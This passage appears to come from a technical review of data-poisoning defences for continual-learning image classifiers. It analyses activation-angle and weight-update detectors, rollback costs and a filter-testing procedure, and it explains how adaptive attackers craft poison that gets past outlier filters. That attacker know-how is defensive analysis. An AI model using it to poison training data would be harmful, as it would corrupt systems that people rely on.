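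The angle therefore depends only on the average change in all layers except the first. Suppose the activations in a four-layer network change by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on a clean task. The last three changes average 0.4, which gives an angle of about 22 degrees. If a blurred task changes the activations by 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the average is 0.9 and the angle is 42 degrees. The test relies on blurred images changing the network more than clean ones do.

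Pawlak and colleagues call their measurements task vectors. That term usually means differences between a model's weights, whereas their algorithm compares activations.

The defender sets the threshold using one early task that they trust. They train the model on it several times with different random seeds, calculate the angle each time, and choose a high value from the results. These runs show how much the angle varies between random seeds, but not how much it varies between tasks. A clean task that differs greatly from the trusted one, such as medical scans after a series of animal photographs, could easily exceed the threshold. The tests didn't include such a change, because every clean task consisted of ten CIFAR-100 classes.

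The next table gives the percentage of tasks that the test classified correctly. The interquartile range is the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the trusted task's angles.

| Threshold | Clean tasks passed | All classes blurred, caught | Half the classes blurred, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 97.8 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 97.8 | 85 | 70 |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 91.1 | 95 | 70 |
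| 75th percentile | 80.0 | 95 | 80 |

A threshold at the 90th percentile gave the best balance. It would normally flag about one in ten repeated runs on the trusted task, but it flagged only about one in 45 clean tasks in the test. The trusted task was the second in the sequence, and the network may change less on later tasks. If so, a threshold set early would become too lenient later in the stream.

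### How many alarms would be real

Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, but their results don't fit that split. Every rate for clean tasks corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 45, and every rate for poisoned tasks is a multiple of 5%, which fits a total of 20. With those totals, the 90th-percentile threshold passed 44 clean tasks and caught 17 fully blurred ones. That makes 61 of 65 answers correct, or 93.8%, which matches the overall accuracy they report. With a 92/8 split, the same rates would have given 96.8%.

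Poisoned tasks therefore made up about 31% of the test set, which makes false alarms look rarer among the alarms than they would be in practice. Let $\pi$ be the share of tasks that are poisoned, $R$ the detection rate and $F$ the share of clean tasks flagged by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)} .$$

With $F = 1/45$, the 90th-percentile threshold gives these values:

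| Share of tasks poisoned | Precision, all classes blurred | Precision, half the classes blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 31%, as in the test | 94% | 93% |
| 8%, as stated | 77% | 73% |
| 1% | 28% | 24% |

In a stream of 1,000 tasks with ten fully blurred ones, the test would flag about 8.5 poisoned tasks and 22 clean ones. These estimates are rough because $F$ comes from a single false alarm in 45 clean tasks. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 12%, so precision at 1% poisoning could be as low as 7% or above 90%. Pawlak and colleagues also chose the best of five thresholds on the same tasks they used to evaluate it, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

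### What a rollback costs

A false alarm makes the learner lose a whole task, which in Split CIFAR-100 means it never learns ten of the classes. Pawlak and colleagues measured detection, not the accuracy of a learner that skips flagged tasks, but the LwF table allows an estimate. If a learner skips the fourth task, scores zero on it and keeps its clean accuracy on the other five, its average accuracy is about 38.5%.

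A rollback would leave the average at 38.5%, slightly less than the 39.1% of the learner that trained on the blurred task, so it may not improve the average even when the alarm is correct. It would still help the earlier tasks, which would keep about 30.6% instead of 17.3%. After a false alarm, a rollback would lower the average by about ten points, from 48.8% to 38.5%.

If poisoned tasks are rare, it seems better to hold a flagged task back for inspection than to delete it. A person would notice strong blur after looking at a few images, and the supplier might have the originals. If the data turn out to be clean, the defender can still train on them later.

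A rollback also has to restore more than the weights. Hu and Duan restore EWC's importance values and reference parameters together with the model, because these would otherwise keep pulling it towards the poisoned solution. A learner with a replay memory or a generator would need saved copies of those too.

If the defender notices the poison two tasks after the poisoned one, restoring the old weights also removes what the model learned from the two clean tasks. Keeping several saved models lets the defender go back further but doesn't avoid this loss unless the data from the clean tasks are still available for retraining.

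### Comparing consecutive updates

Hu and Duan detect poisoning from the weights rather than the activations. Their method, task-to-task verification, combines the last two weight changes so that the model's earlier history cancels out. This is meant to avoid flagging clean tasks that correct earlier damage.

A model with a single parameter is enough to show how this works. Let $m_t$ be the value that would suit task $t$ best on its own. A regularisation-based learner ends up between that value and its previous one:

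$$w_t = (1-c)\,m_t + c\,w_{t-1},$$

where $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. For this model, Hu and Duan's score works out as

$$d_t = \frac{\bigl|(w_t - w_{t-1}) - c\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2})\bigr|}{1-c} = |m_t - m_{t-1}| .$$

The score is therefore the distance between the best values of two consecutive tasks and no longer depends on the older weight $w_{t-2}$. In the example below, $c$ is 0.5, the model starts at 10 and the second task is poisoned. The example omits rollback so that the later effects are visible.

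| Task | Best value for the task | Parameter after training | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clean | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 2, poisoned | 30 | 20 | +10 | 20 |
| 3, clean | 10 | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| 4, clean | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The parameter is still moving back towards 10 during the fourth task, but the score has already returned to zero. A test based on the size of the change alone could have flagged that clean task.

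For a model with many parameters, write $u_t$ for the change in the weights during task $t$. The score becomes

$$d_t = \bigl\|P_t\,u_t - Q_t\,u_{t-1}\bigr\| .$$

Hu and Duan calculate the matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ from the penalty and from the curvature of the loss on both tasks. The matrices limit the comparison to directions that both tasks' data cover. For neural networks the cancellation is only approximate, because the derivation ignores higher-order terms.

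Clean tasks also differ a little, so the score is never exactly zero. In the experiments, the defender raises an alarm when the score exceeds 2.5 times the average of the previous five. If those five scores are all 2, the limit is 5, but if one of them is an undetected or uncorrected peak of 20, the limit rises to 14. It therefore seems wise to leave flagged scores out of the average.

The score can't be used to tell which of the two tasks is poisoned. In the example, it is 20 whether a poisoned task follows a clean one or a clean task follows a poisoned one. Hu and Duan's algorithm therefore returns to $w_{t-2}$ and discards both tasks. If ten poisoned tasks each have clean neighbours, the learner loses 20 tasks, half of them clean. In their description of the experiments, however, the learner returns only to the model saved before the current task. This keeps the previous task when only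 the current one is poisoned, but leaves the damage in place if the previous task was the poisoned one.

Two consecutive tasks with the same poison may also produce a low score, because the score measures only the difference between them. In the one-parameter model, two tasks that each have a best value of 30 would produce a score of zero. The defender would have to catch the first task when it arrives.

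### Storage and the published test

The full method stores two sets of weights and three square matrices, or $3p^2 + 2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters. Even for a small linear classifier with 768 inputs and 100 classes, which has 76,800 weights, the matrices alone need about 71 gigabytes at four bytes per number. If the defender keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, the total falls to $5p$ numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes for this classifier. Hu and Duan used a diagonal approximation of the curvature in their experiments.

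Hu and Duan randomly divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images each, and poisoned ten tasks in each dataset. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear classifier on features from a large pretrained image model. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. The method detected all ten poisoned tasks on both datasets. After discarding the flagged tasks, the CIFAR-100 learner was about as accurate as one that had never been attacked. They don't state how many clean tasks the method flagged.

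The poison in the CIFAR-100 test was easy to detect. The attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every training image in the task, which shifted every image's feature vector by $10\sqrt{768} \approx 277$ in the same direction. A defender could have noticed this before training by comparing the average features of the new task with those of earlier tasks.

The clean tasks also made detection easier because each was a random sample from the same classes. Their best parameters differed only by chance, so the scores stayed stable. In Split CIFAR-100, every task has new classes, and the best parameters change each time. Normal scores would be higher, and an attack would have to cause a larger change to exceed 2.5 times their average. Discarding tasks also did little harm because the tasks shared the same classes. A learner that loses two of these 100 tasks loses 2% of its images but still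 trains on every class.

Without the detector, a learner that replayed five stored images per class on CIFAR-100 and ten on CIFAR-10 was more accurate than EWC during the attacks. This is consistent with Pawlak and colleagues' finding that a clean memory protects the learner. But when the attacker could poison every task with carefully chosen noise, the replay learner did significantly worse than the regularisation methods.

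### What the convergence theorem covers

Hu and Duan also prove that task-to-task verification works under certain conditions. If the attacker poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks, the model's expected squared error is at most of the order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of at least one false alarm over the whole stream. With ten poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000, so the error shrinks as clean tasks accumulate. If the attacker instead poisons a tenth of all tasks, $K^2/T$ equals $T/100$ and grows, so the bound no longer guarantees anything useful.

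The theorem covers linear regression, where the model predicts numbers, and assumes the attacker can change the target numbers in the training data but not the inputs. It also assumes that all clean tasks share the same true parameters, so learning a new task never requires forgetting an old one. The CIFAR-100 experiment doesn't meet these conditions because its attacker changed the input features and left the labels alone. The experiment also used the rolling threshold instead of the one in the proof. The theorem and the experiment therefore each support the method without confirming each other.

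Flipping class labels leaves the inputs unchanged, as does the theorem's attack. But an attacker who inserts aeroplanes into a task of birds and cats also adds new inputs, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

### When no penalty is enough

Hu and Duan's impossibility theorem applies only to regularisation-based learners. The theorem is that if an attacker can keep poisoning tasks throughout the stream and shift their data in the same direction each time, no penalty, even one strong enough to reject a task altogether, can guarantee that the model ends up at the right answer.

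The proof uses the one-parameter learner. If the true value is 5 and the attacker adds 2 to every observation, the data look exactly like clean data with a true value of 7. A learner that keeps adapting ends up at 7, and one that stops adapting keeps part of its initial error, so no setting of the penalty reliably leads to 5.

The theorem also covers noise with a mean of zero, if its variance grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Averaging over $T$ tasks reduces the variance by a factor of $T$ at most. If the variance is 100 for 100 tasks and 10,000 for 10,000 tasks, averaging leaves at least 1 in both cases, so a longer stream doesn't reduce the error.

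Hu and Duan state the result for attackers who poison a constant share of tasks, but the attacker in their proof poisons all of them. The proof therefore doesn't show that defence is impossible when, say, a tenth of the tasks are poisoned and the rest agree with one another. The theorem also doesn't cover a defender with a few trusted observations. In the example, a handful of verified values near 5 would expose a model that has settled at 7.

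Rejecting tasks does not help when nearly all of them are poisoned, because the learner would have almost nothing left to train on. For attacks with limited noise and no consistent shift, Hu and Duan propose keeping every task and adjusting the penalty in the directions where noise affects the model most. They report that this reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100. The method is not designed for label flipping or PACOL, which both push the model in a consistent direction.

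### Tasks with only 1% poison

Neither study tested a task in which 1% of the samples are flipped or crafted with PACOL. Pawlak and colleagues had no reason to test at that level, because their corruption attack does almost no harm there. Hu and Duan changed every sample in their poisoned CIFAR-100 tasks, so their detection rates don't apply to the sparse attacks in the PACOL experiments.

The activation test would probably have difficulty detecting such a task. It averages activations over the incoming images, of which 99% are clean, so the poisoned ones have little effect on the average. The damage shows up mainly on images of the target task, which the test never runs through the model. A defender with some stored images of earlier tasks could measure the activation changes on those instead, but this variant is untested.

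The score from consecutive updates can miss sparse poison when tasks are small. Suppose that a task's best value is the average of its samples, and that 1% of the samples lie three standard deviations away from the rest in the same direction. These samples move the average by 0.03 standard deviations. With 500 samples per task, the averages of two clean tasks typically differ by about 0.06, so ordinary variation would hide the poison. With 10,000 samples per task, the typical difference is only 0.014, and the score would exceed 2.5 times its usual average roughly half the time. Larger tasks may therefore make sparse poison easier to detect, though a neural network that learns new classes will behave less predictably than an average.

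Neither study included the noise attack of Abbasi and colleagues, which would be a more natural next test for both detectors. Like blur, it alters every image of a task, but the noise is optimised to cause forgetting. The detectors might catch it because it changes the model a lot, or miss it because the network still responds to the images almost normally.

All of these tests look for forgetting indirectly. Han and colleagues point out that regularisation-based learners are vulnerable because they can't track their accuracy on earlier tasks. A defender who can keep 100 verified images of each task could measure that accuracy before and after every update. At 87% accuracy, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven points either way. On Split MNIST, 1% poison caused drops of 64 points with flipped digits and 15 with crafted ones, which would both be large enough to detect.

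The rollback limit would have to allow for ordinary forgetting, which the defender can estimate from the drops after trusted tasks. The 100 images should also stay out of training, because a model that replays them may memorise them and keep classifying them correctly after forgetting the rest of the task.

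## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Most of the filter tests described so far used attackers who ignored the filter. Liu and Ditzler, for example, picked their flipped samples at random. A detection rate measured this way can be far too optimistic, because an attacker who knows how the filter works can mount an adaptive attack, changing the poison until it passes. The attacker may not need to know which filter the defender uses, since there are only a few common outlier scores and the same poison can sometimes pass all of them.

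### Poison that passes several filters

Koh and colleagues showed this in 2018 on linear classifiers and fixed datasets. They tested five filters, each removing 5% of every class. One used the centroid distance and another used the slab score. The others removed samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, samples with a high loss, and samples that fit badly into a lower-dimensional summary of the data (the SVD filter). Koh and colleagues built new attacks that got past these filters. None of the existing attacks they tried had succeeded, so a defender who tested only those would have thought the filters safe.

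One of their methods was to group the poisoned samples, which gets them past the neighbour filter, much as grouping evaded Local Outlier Factor in the six-sample example. Fitting a group also reduces the total training loss more than fitting one isolated sample, so the model fits the group more closely and the group's loss is lower. The SVD summary is also more likely to include the group's direction.

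An attacker can group poisoned samples together without necessarily weakening the attack. In a linear support vector machine (SVM), a sample that the model gets wrong, or only barely right, has the gradient $-yx$, where $x$ is its feature vector and $y$ its label, $+1$ or $-1$. Two poisoned samples labelled $+1$ at $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$ therefore have a total gradient of $-(4,4)$, and so do two copies of their average, $(2,2)$. If the original samples pass a filter whose permitted region is convex, such as a ball around the centroid, their average passes too. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points, one for each label, can reproduce any attack on a two-class linear SVM, provided the permitted region for each class is convex and stays fixed. Removing exact duplicates is a weak countermeasure, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

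Grouping doesn't work against the centroid and slab filters, because 3% of poisoned samples can hardly move a class average. Here the attacker treats the filter's threshold $\tau_y$ as a constraint:

$$\max_{\text{poison}}\; \text{test error} \quad \text{subject to } s(x,y) \le \tau_y \text{ for every poisoned sample.}$$

The attacker moves each sample in the direction that raises the test error, then pulls it back to the nearest permitted point if it has gone too far. If the limit is 5 units from the centroid and a step ends 7 units away, the attacker moves the sample back to 5 units.

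The loss filter is harder to plan for, because its scores come from a model trained on the poison. Koh and colleagues therefore chose in advance a bad model for the defender to end up with. They found candidates by training on the clean data plus some test samples with flipped labels, then searched for poisoned samples with a low loss under the bad model, so that the loss filter would not flag them if the attack worked. With the loss filter in place, the error on one dataset reached about 24%, compared with 10% without this step.

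That dataset was Enron, a collection of e-mails used for spam detection, where the error without poison was 3%. On IMDB film reviews, classified as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues tested each filter separately, and these errors are for the filter that protected best in each case. The attacks had little effect on images of 1s and 7s, though an attack on all ten MNIST digits raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%. Whether an attacker can evade a filter and still do serious harm therefore depends a good deal on the data.

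The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or training algorithm without adapting the attack, the loss filter became much more effective, but the attack still worked against the other four filters. They warn that an attack on a neural network might fail with a different random seed, so the results may not carry over to the networks used in continual learning.

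No published experiment seems to have run an adaptive version of label flipping or PACOL against a sample filter in continual learning. Pawlak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that poisoning in continual learning was largely unexplored, and their detection tests used ordinary blur that was not tuned to evade the detector. Hu and Duan come closer in theory, since their verification test limits how much poison an attacker can add to a task without triggering an alarm.

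### What evasion costs the attacker

A filter can reduce the damage even if it never catches an adaptive attacker, because poison that passes may have to be weaker. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied this for LASSO regression, a linear method that also selects which features to use. They started with an existing attack that maximises damage $W(x)$ and added a penalty for looking unusual:

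$$\max_x\; W(x) - \phi\,\Lambda(x),$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how easily an outlier filter would detect the sample and $\phi$ how much the attacker cares.

The experiments mixed two poisoned samples with 40 ordinary ones, using data on spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Isolation Forest, a one-class SVM and a simple distance filter all gave the original attack's samples the highest outlier scores on every dataset. When the attack included a penalty modelled on the distance filter, the poisoned samples rarely had the highest score. The penalty also helped the attack evade the SVM, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, even though it wasn't modelled on them.

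Another experiment added one poisoned sample to 50 clean ones with two features each. Without a filter, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the sample had to pass a distance filter, accuracy fell only to about 94%, so the filter prevented roughly three quarters of the loss even though it did not remove the sample. If the attacker overestimated the threshold, the filter removed the sample and the attack had no effect.

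Frederickson and colleagues recommend a very sensitive filter in this case, but their results hardly support that. Accuracy was 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% with distance limits of 1, 3 and 5. The strictest limit protected no better than the middle one, and as they point out, a strict filter also rejects clean data that has drifted. A continual learner would probably do better with a looser limit.

The same reasoning applies to a gradient filter. In the two-parameter example given earlier, the flipped sample D had a product of −12 with the old task's gradient, and the filter rejected anything below −5. An attacker who knows that limit can submit samples with a product of exactly −5, but needs 2.4 times as many to do the same damage as samples like D. An attacker who controls only 1% of the data may not be able to add that many.

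The PACOL results on digits fit this pattern, since a filter that only made attackers switch from flipping labels to crafting samples would force them to use a much weaker poison. But an attacker could also keep flipping labels and use only the images that pass the filter. Nobody knows whether those images would do as much harm as ordinary flipped samples.

Samples with flipped labels can be harder to detect than optimised ones. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reports this for linear classifiers on fixed datasets, where the optimised samples lay far from the genuine data and were easy to remove, while the flipped samples lay closer. In the PACOL tests, where flipped samples were easier to detect, they came from a different task, and a pixel limit kept the crafted samples close to real images.

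The amount of poison matters too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that adding more poison raised detection only slightly once a backdoor attack already worked almost every time, although it started from the hypothesis that attackers who add more poison than they need become easier to detect. A defender should therefore measure detection at several poisoning rates instead of assuming that it rises steadily.

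### Accuracy after filtering

A filter that catches 60% of the flipped samples may restore more than 60% of the lost accuracy, or much less. Suppose that each of the last two tasks in Rotation MNIST has 10,000 samples, of which 300 are flipped. With a 5% removal budget, such a filter removes 180 flipped samples and 320 clean ones from each task. That leaves 120 flipped samples among 9,500, or 1.26%.

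Liu and Ditzler measured accuracy on the target task with 1% and 3% flipped samples, so linear interpolation between the two gives a rough estimate of accuracy at 1.26%. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Learner | Clean | 3% flipped | After filtering (estimate) | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay (DGR) | 93.3 | 22.4 | 46.0 | 33% |
| Online EWC | 64.8 | 41.9 | 52.4 | 46% |
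| SI | 54.5 | 29.5 | 42.7 | 53% |
| EWC | 63.2 | 41.1 | 58.2 | 78% |

The same filter recovers a third of the loss for generative replay and over three quarters for EWC. Generative replay loses 44 points to the first 1% of flipped samples and only 27 to the next 2%, so the poison that remains after filtering still causes most of the damage. EWC loses just two points to the first 1% and 20 to the next 2%.

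The straight line adds some error, but the result for generative replay doesn't depend on it. Even if the filter left exactly 1% of flipped samples, accuracy would be 49.6%, which recovers 38% of the loss. The estimates also assume that losing 320 clean samples does no harm and that the remaining flipped samples are as harmful as the average one, though they may be less harmful if the filter removes the most extreme samples first.

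Crafted samples follow a similar pattern for this learner. Cutting them from 3% to 1% would restore only 2.6 of the 8.5 points lost.

### A test procedure

A defender can test a filter before relying on it, using a stream of tasks with trusted data:

1. Set the filter's threshold on clean tasks so that it removes a fixed share of clean samples, such as 2%. Use different tasks for the rest of the test, and don't adjust the threshold again.
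2. Plant flipped samples in some of the later tasks, at rates such as 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Do the same with crafted samples in a separate copy of the data.
3. Count how many planted samples the filter catches. Report each kind of poison and each rate separately, with a confidence interval, along with the share of clean samples removed.
4. Train the learner on the poisoned data, on the filtered data, and on the poisoned data after removing the same number of samples at random. Also train it on clean data with and without the filter.
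5. Measure accuracy on every task, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with an attacker who knows the filter and its threshold.
7. Run the filter on an honest but unusual task, and check what it removes and how well the learner still learns that task.

With two kinds of poison, three poisoning rates and five seeds, step 4 takes 90 training runs on poisoned data and ten on clean data. This is manageable for small image benchmarks. For a large model, the defender may have to test fewer poisoning rates but should still retrain the model, because detection rates alone don't measure how much accuracy the filter restores.

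Fixing the share of clean samples removed makes filters easier to compare. It also makes a rise in removals a useful warning sign. If the filter normally removes about 200 samples from a task of 10,000 and suddenly removes 300, someone should look at them. A filter that always discards the top 5% doesn't provide this signal, because it removes 500 samples from every task of that size.

A filter that catches 60 of 100 planted samples has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. With 600 of 1,000, the interval shrinks to about 57% to 63%. Running the filter again on the same 100 samples doesn't narrow the interval, so each run needs new ones. Training results can also vary a lot. For generative replay on Rotation MNIST, Liu and Ditzler report a margin of 0.2 points on clean data but 5.5 points with 1% flipped samples, so the poisoned runs need more seeds.

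The defender should vary the target, because a feature extractor trained on the first task may work best when that task is the target. Hu and Duan's description of an attacker suggests also varying the number of poisoned tasks, the strength of the poison, and whether it pushes the data in a consistent direction. Old tasks other than the target are also worth checking. In the Rotation MNIST experiment, a 3% share of flipped samples aimed at the first task lowered accuracy on the second from 95.8% to 85.8%.

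Random removal shows how much of any change comes from having less data. It leaves the poisoned share about the same, so accuracy on the target task should stay low. If training on the filtered data gives no better accuracy, the filter isn't protecting that task, whatever its detection rate.

For the adaptive test, the simplest attack is to flip the labels of many target-task images, run the filter on them and plant only those that pass. For crafted samples, the tester can add a penalty to PACOL's objective, much as Frederickson and colleagues did:

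$$\min_{\delta}\; \operatorname{dist}\bigl(g_{\text{craft}}(\delta),\, g_{\text{flip}}\bigr) + \phi \max\bigl(0,\; s(x+\delta, y) - \tau\bigr), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $g_{\text{craft}}$ and $g_{\text{flip}}$ are the gradients of the crafted and flipped samples. The penalty is zero when the sample's score $s$ is below the threshold $\tau$. The tester should try several values of $\phi$ and report the one that leaves the target task with the lowest accuracy. Isolation Forest has no useful gradient, so the tester can craft samples against the centroid distance and check whether they also pass the forest.

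The attack should be designed to evade the filter being tested. Grouped samples are a good test of a neighbour filter, while scattered samples are better for testing a filter that searches for tight clusters. If the filter checks whole tasks, the tester can weaken the blur until the task passes, then measure how much the learner still forgets. If an adaptive attack does no damage, the tester should run it again with the filter switched off. If it still does no damage, its failure is not evidence that the filter works.

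An unusual task could contain digits at a new angle, photographs from a different camera or a class with several distinct subgroups. The total number of removals can hide the loss of a subgroup. Suppose a task has 1,000 bird pictures, 50 of which show birds in flight. A filter that removes 40 pictures discards only 4% of the class, but if all 40 show birds in flight, the learner loses 80% of that subgroup. The accuracy test should therefore include separate results for such subgroups.

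### Signs that a filter is failing

Some problems show up in the test, and others only after the filter is in use:

- The filter catches about the same share of planted samples as random removal would.
- Raising the removal budget discards many more clean samples but hardly any more planted ones.
- Detection drops sharply when the tester places a few planted samples close together.
- The filter catches most planted samples, but accuracy on the target task stays as low as after random removal.
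- Most of the discarded samples come from one class or subgroup, and people who inspect them find nothing wrong.
- The filter catches fewer planted samples in each new task, perhaps because its feature extractor no longer suits the data.
- Accuracy on verified images of an old task falls much more than it did after trusted tasks, while the filter removes no more samples than usual.

The defender can check whether the filter's detection rate is falling by planting a few known flipped and crafted samples in a copy of each incoming task and running the filter on that copy. The learner must never train on the copy. This check can't reveal attacks that don't resemble the planted samples, so the defender also needs the accuracy checks on verified images.
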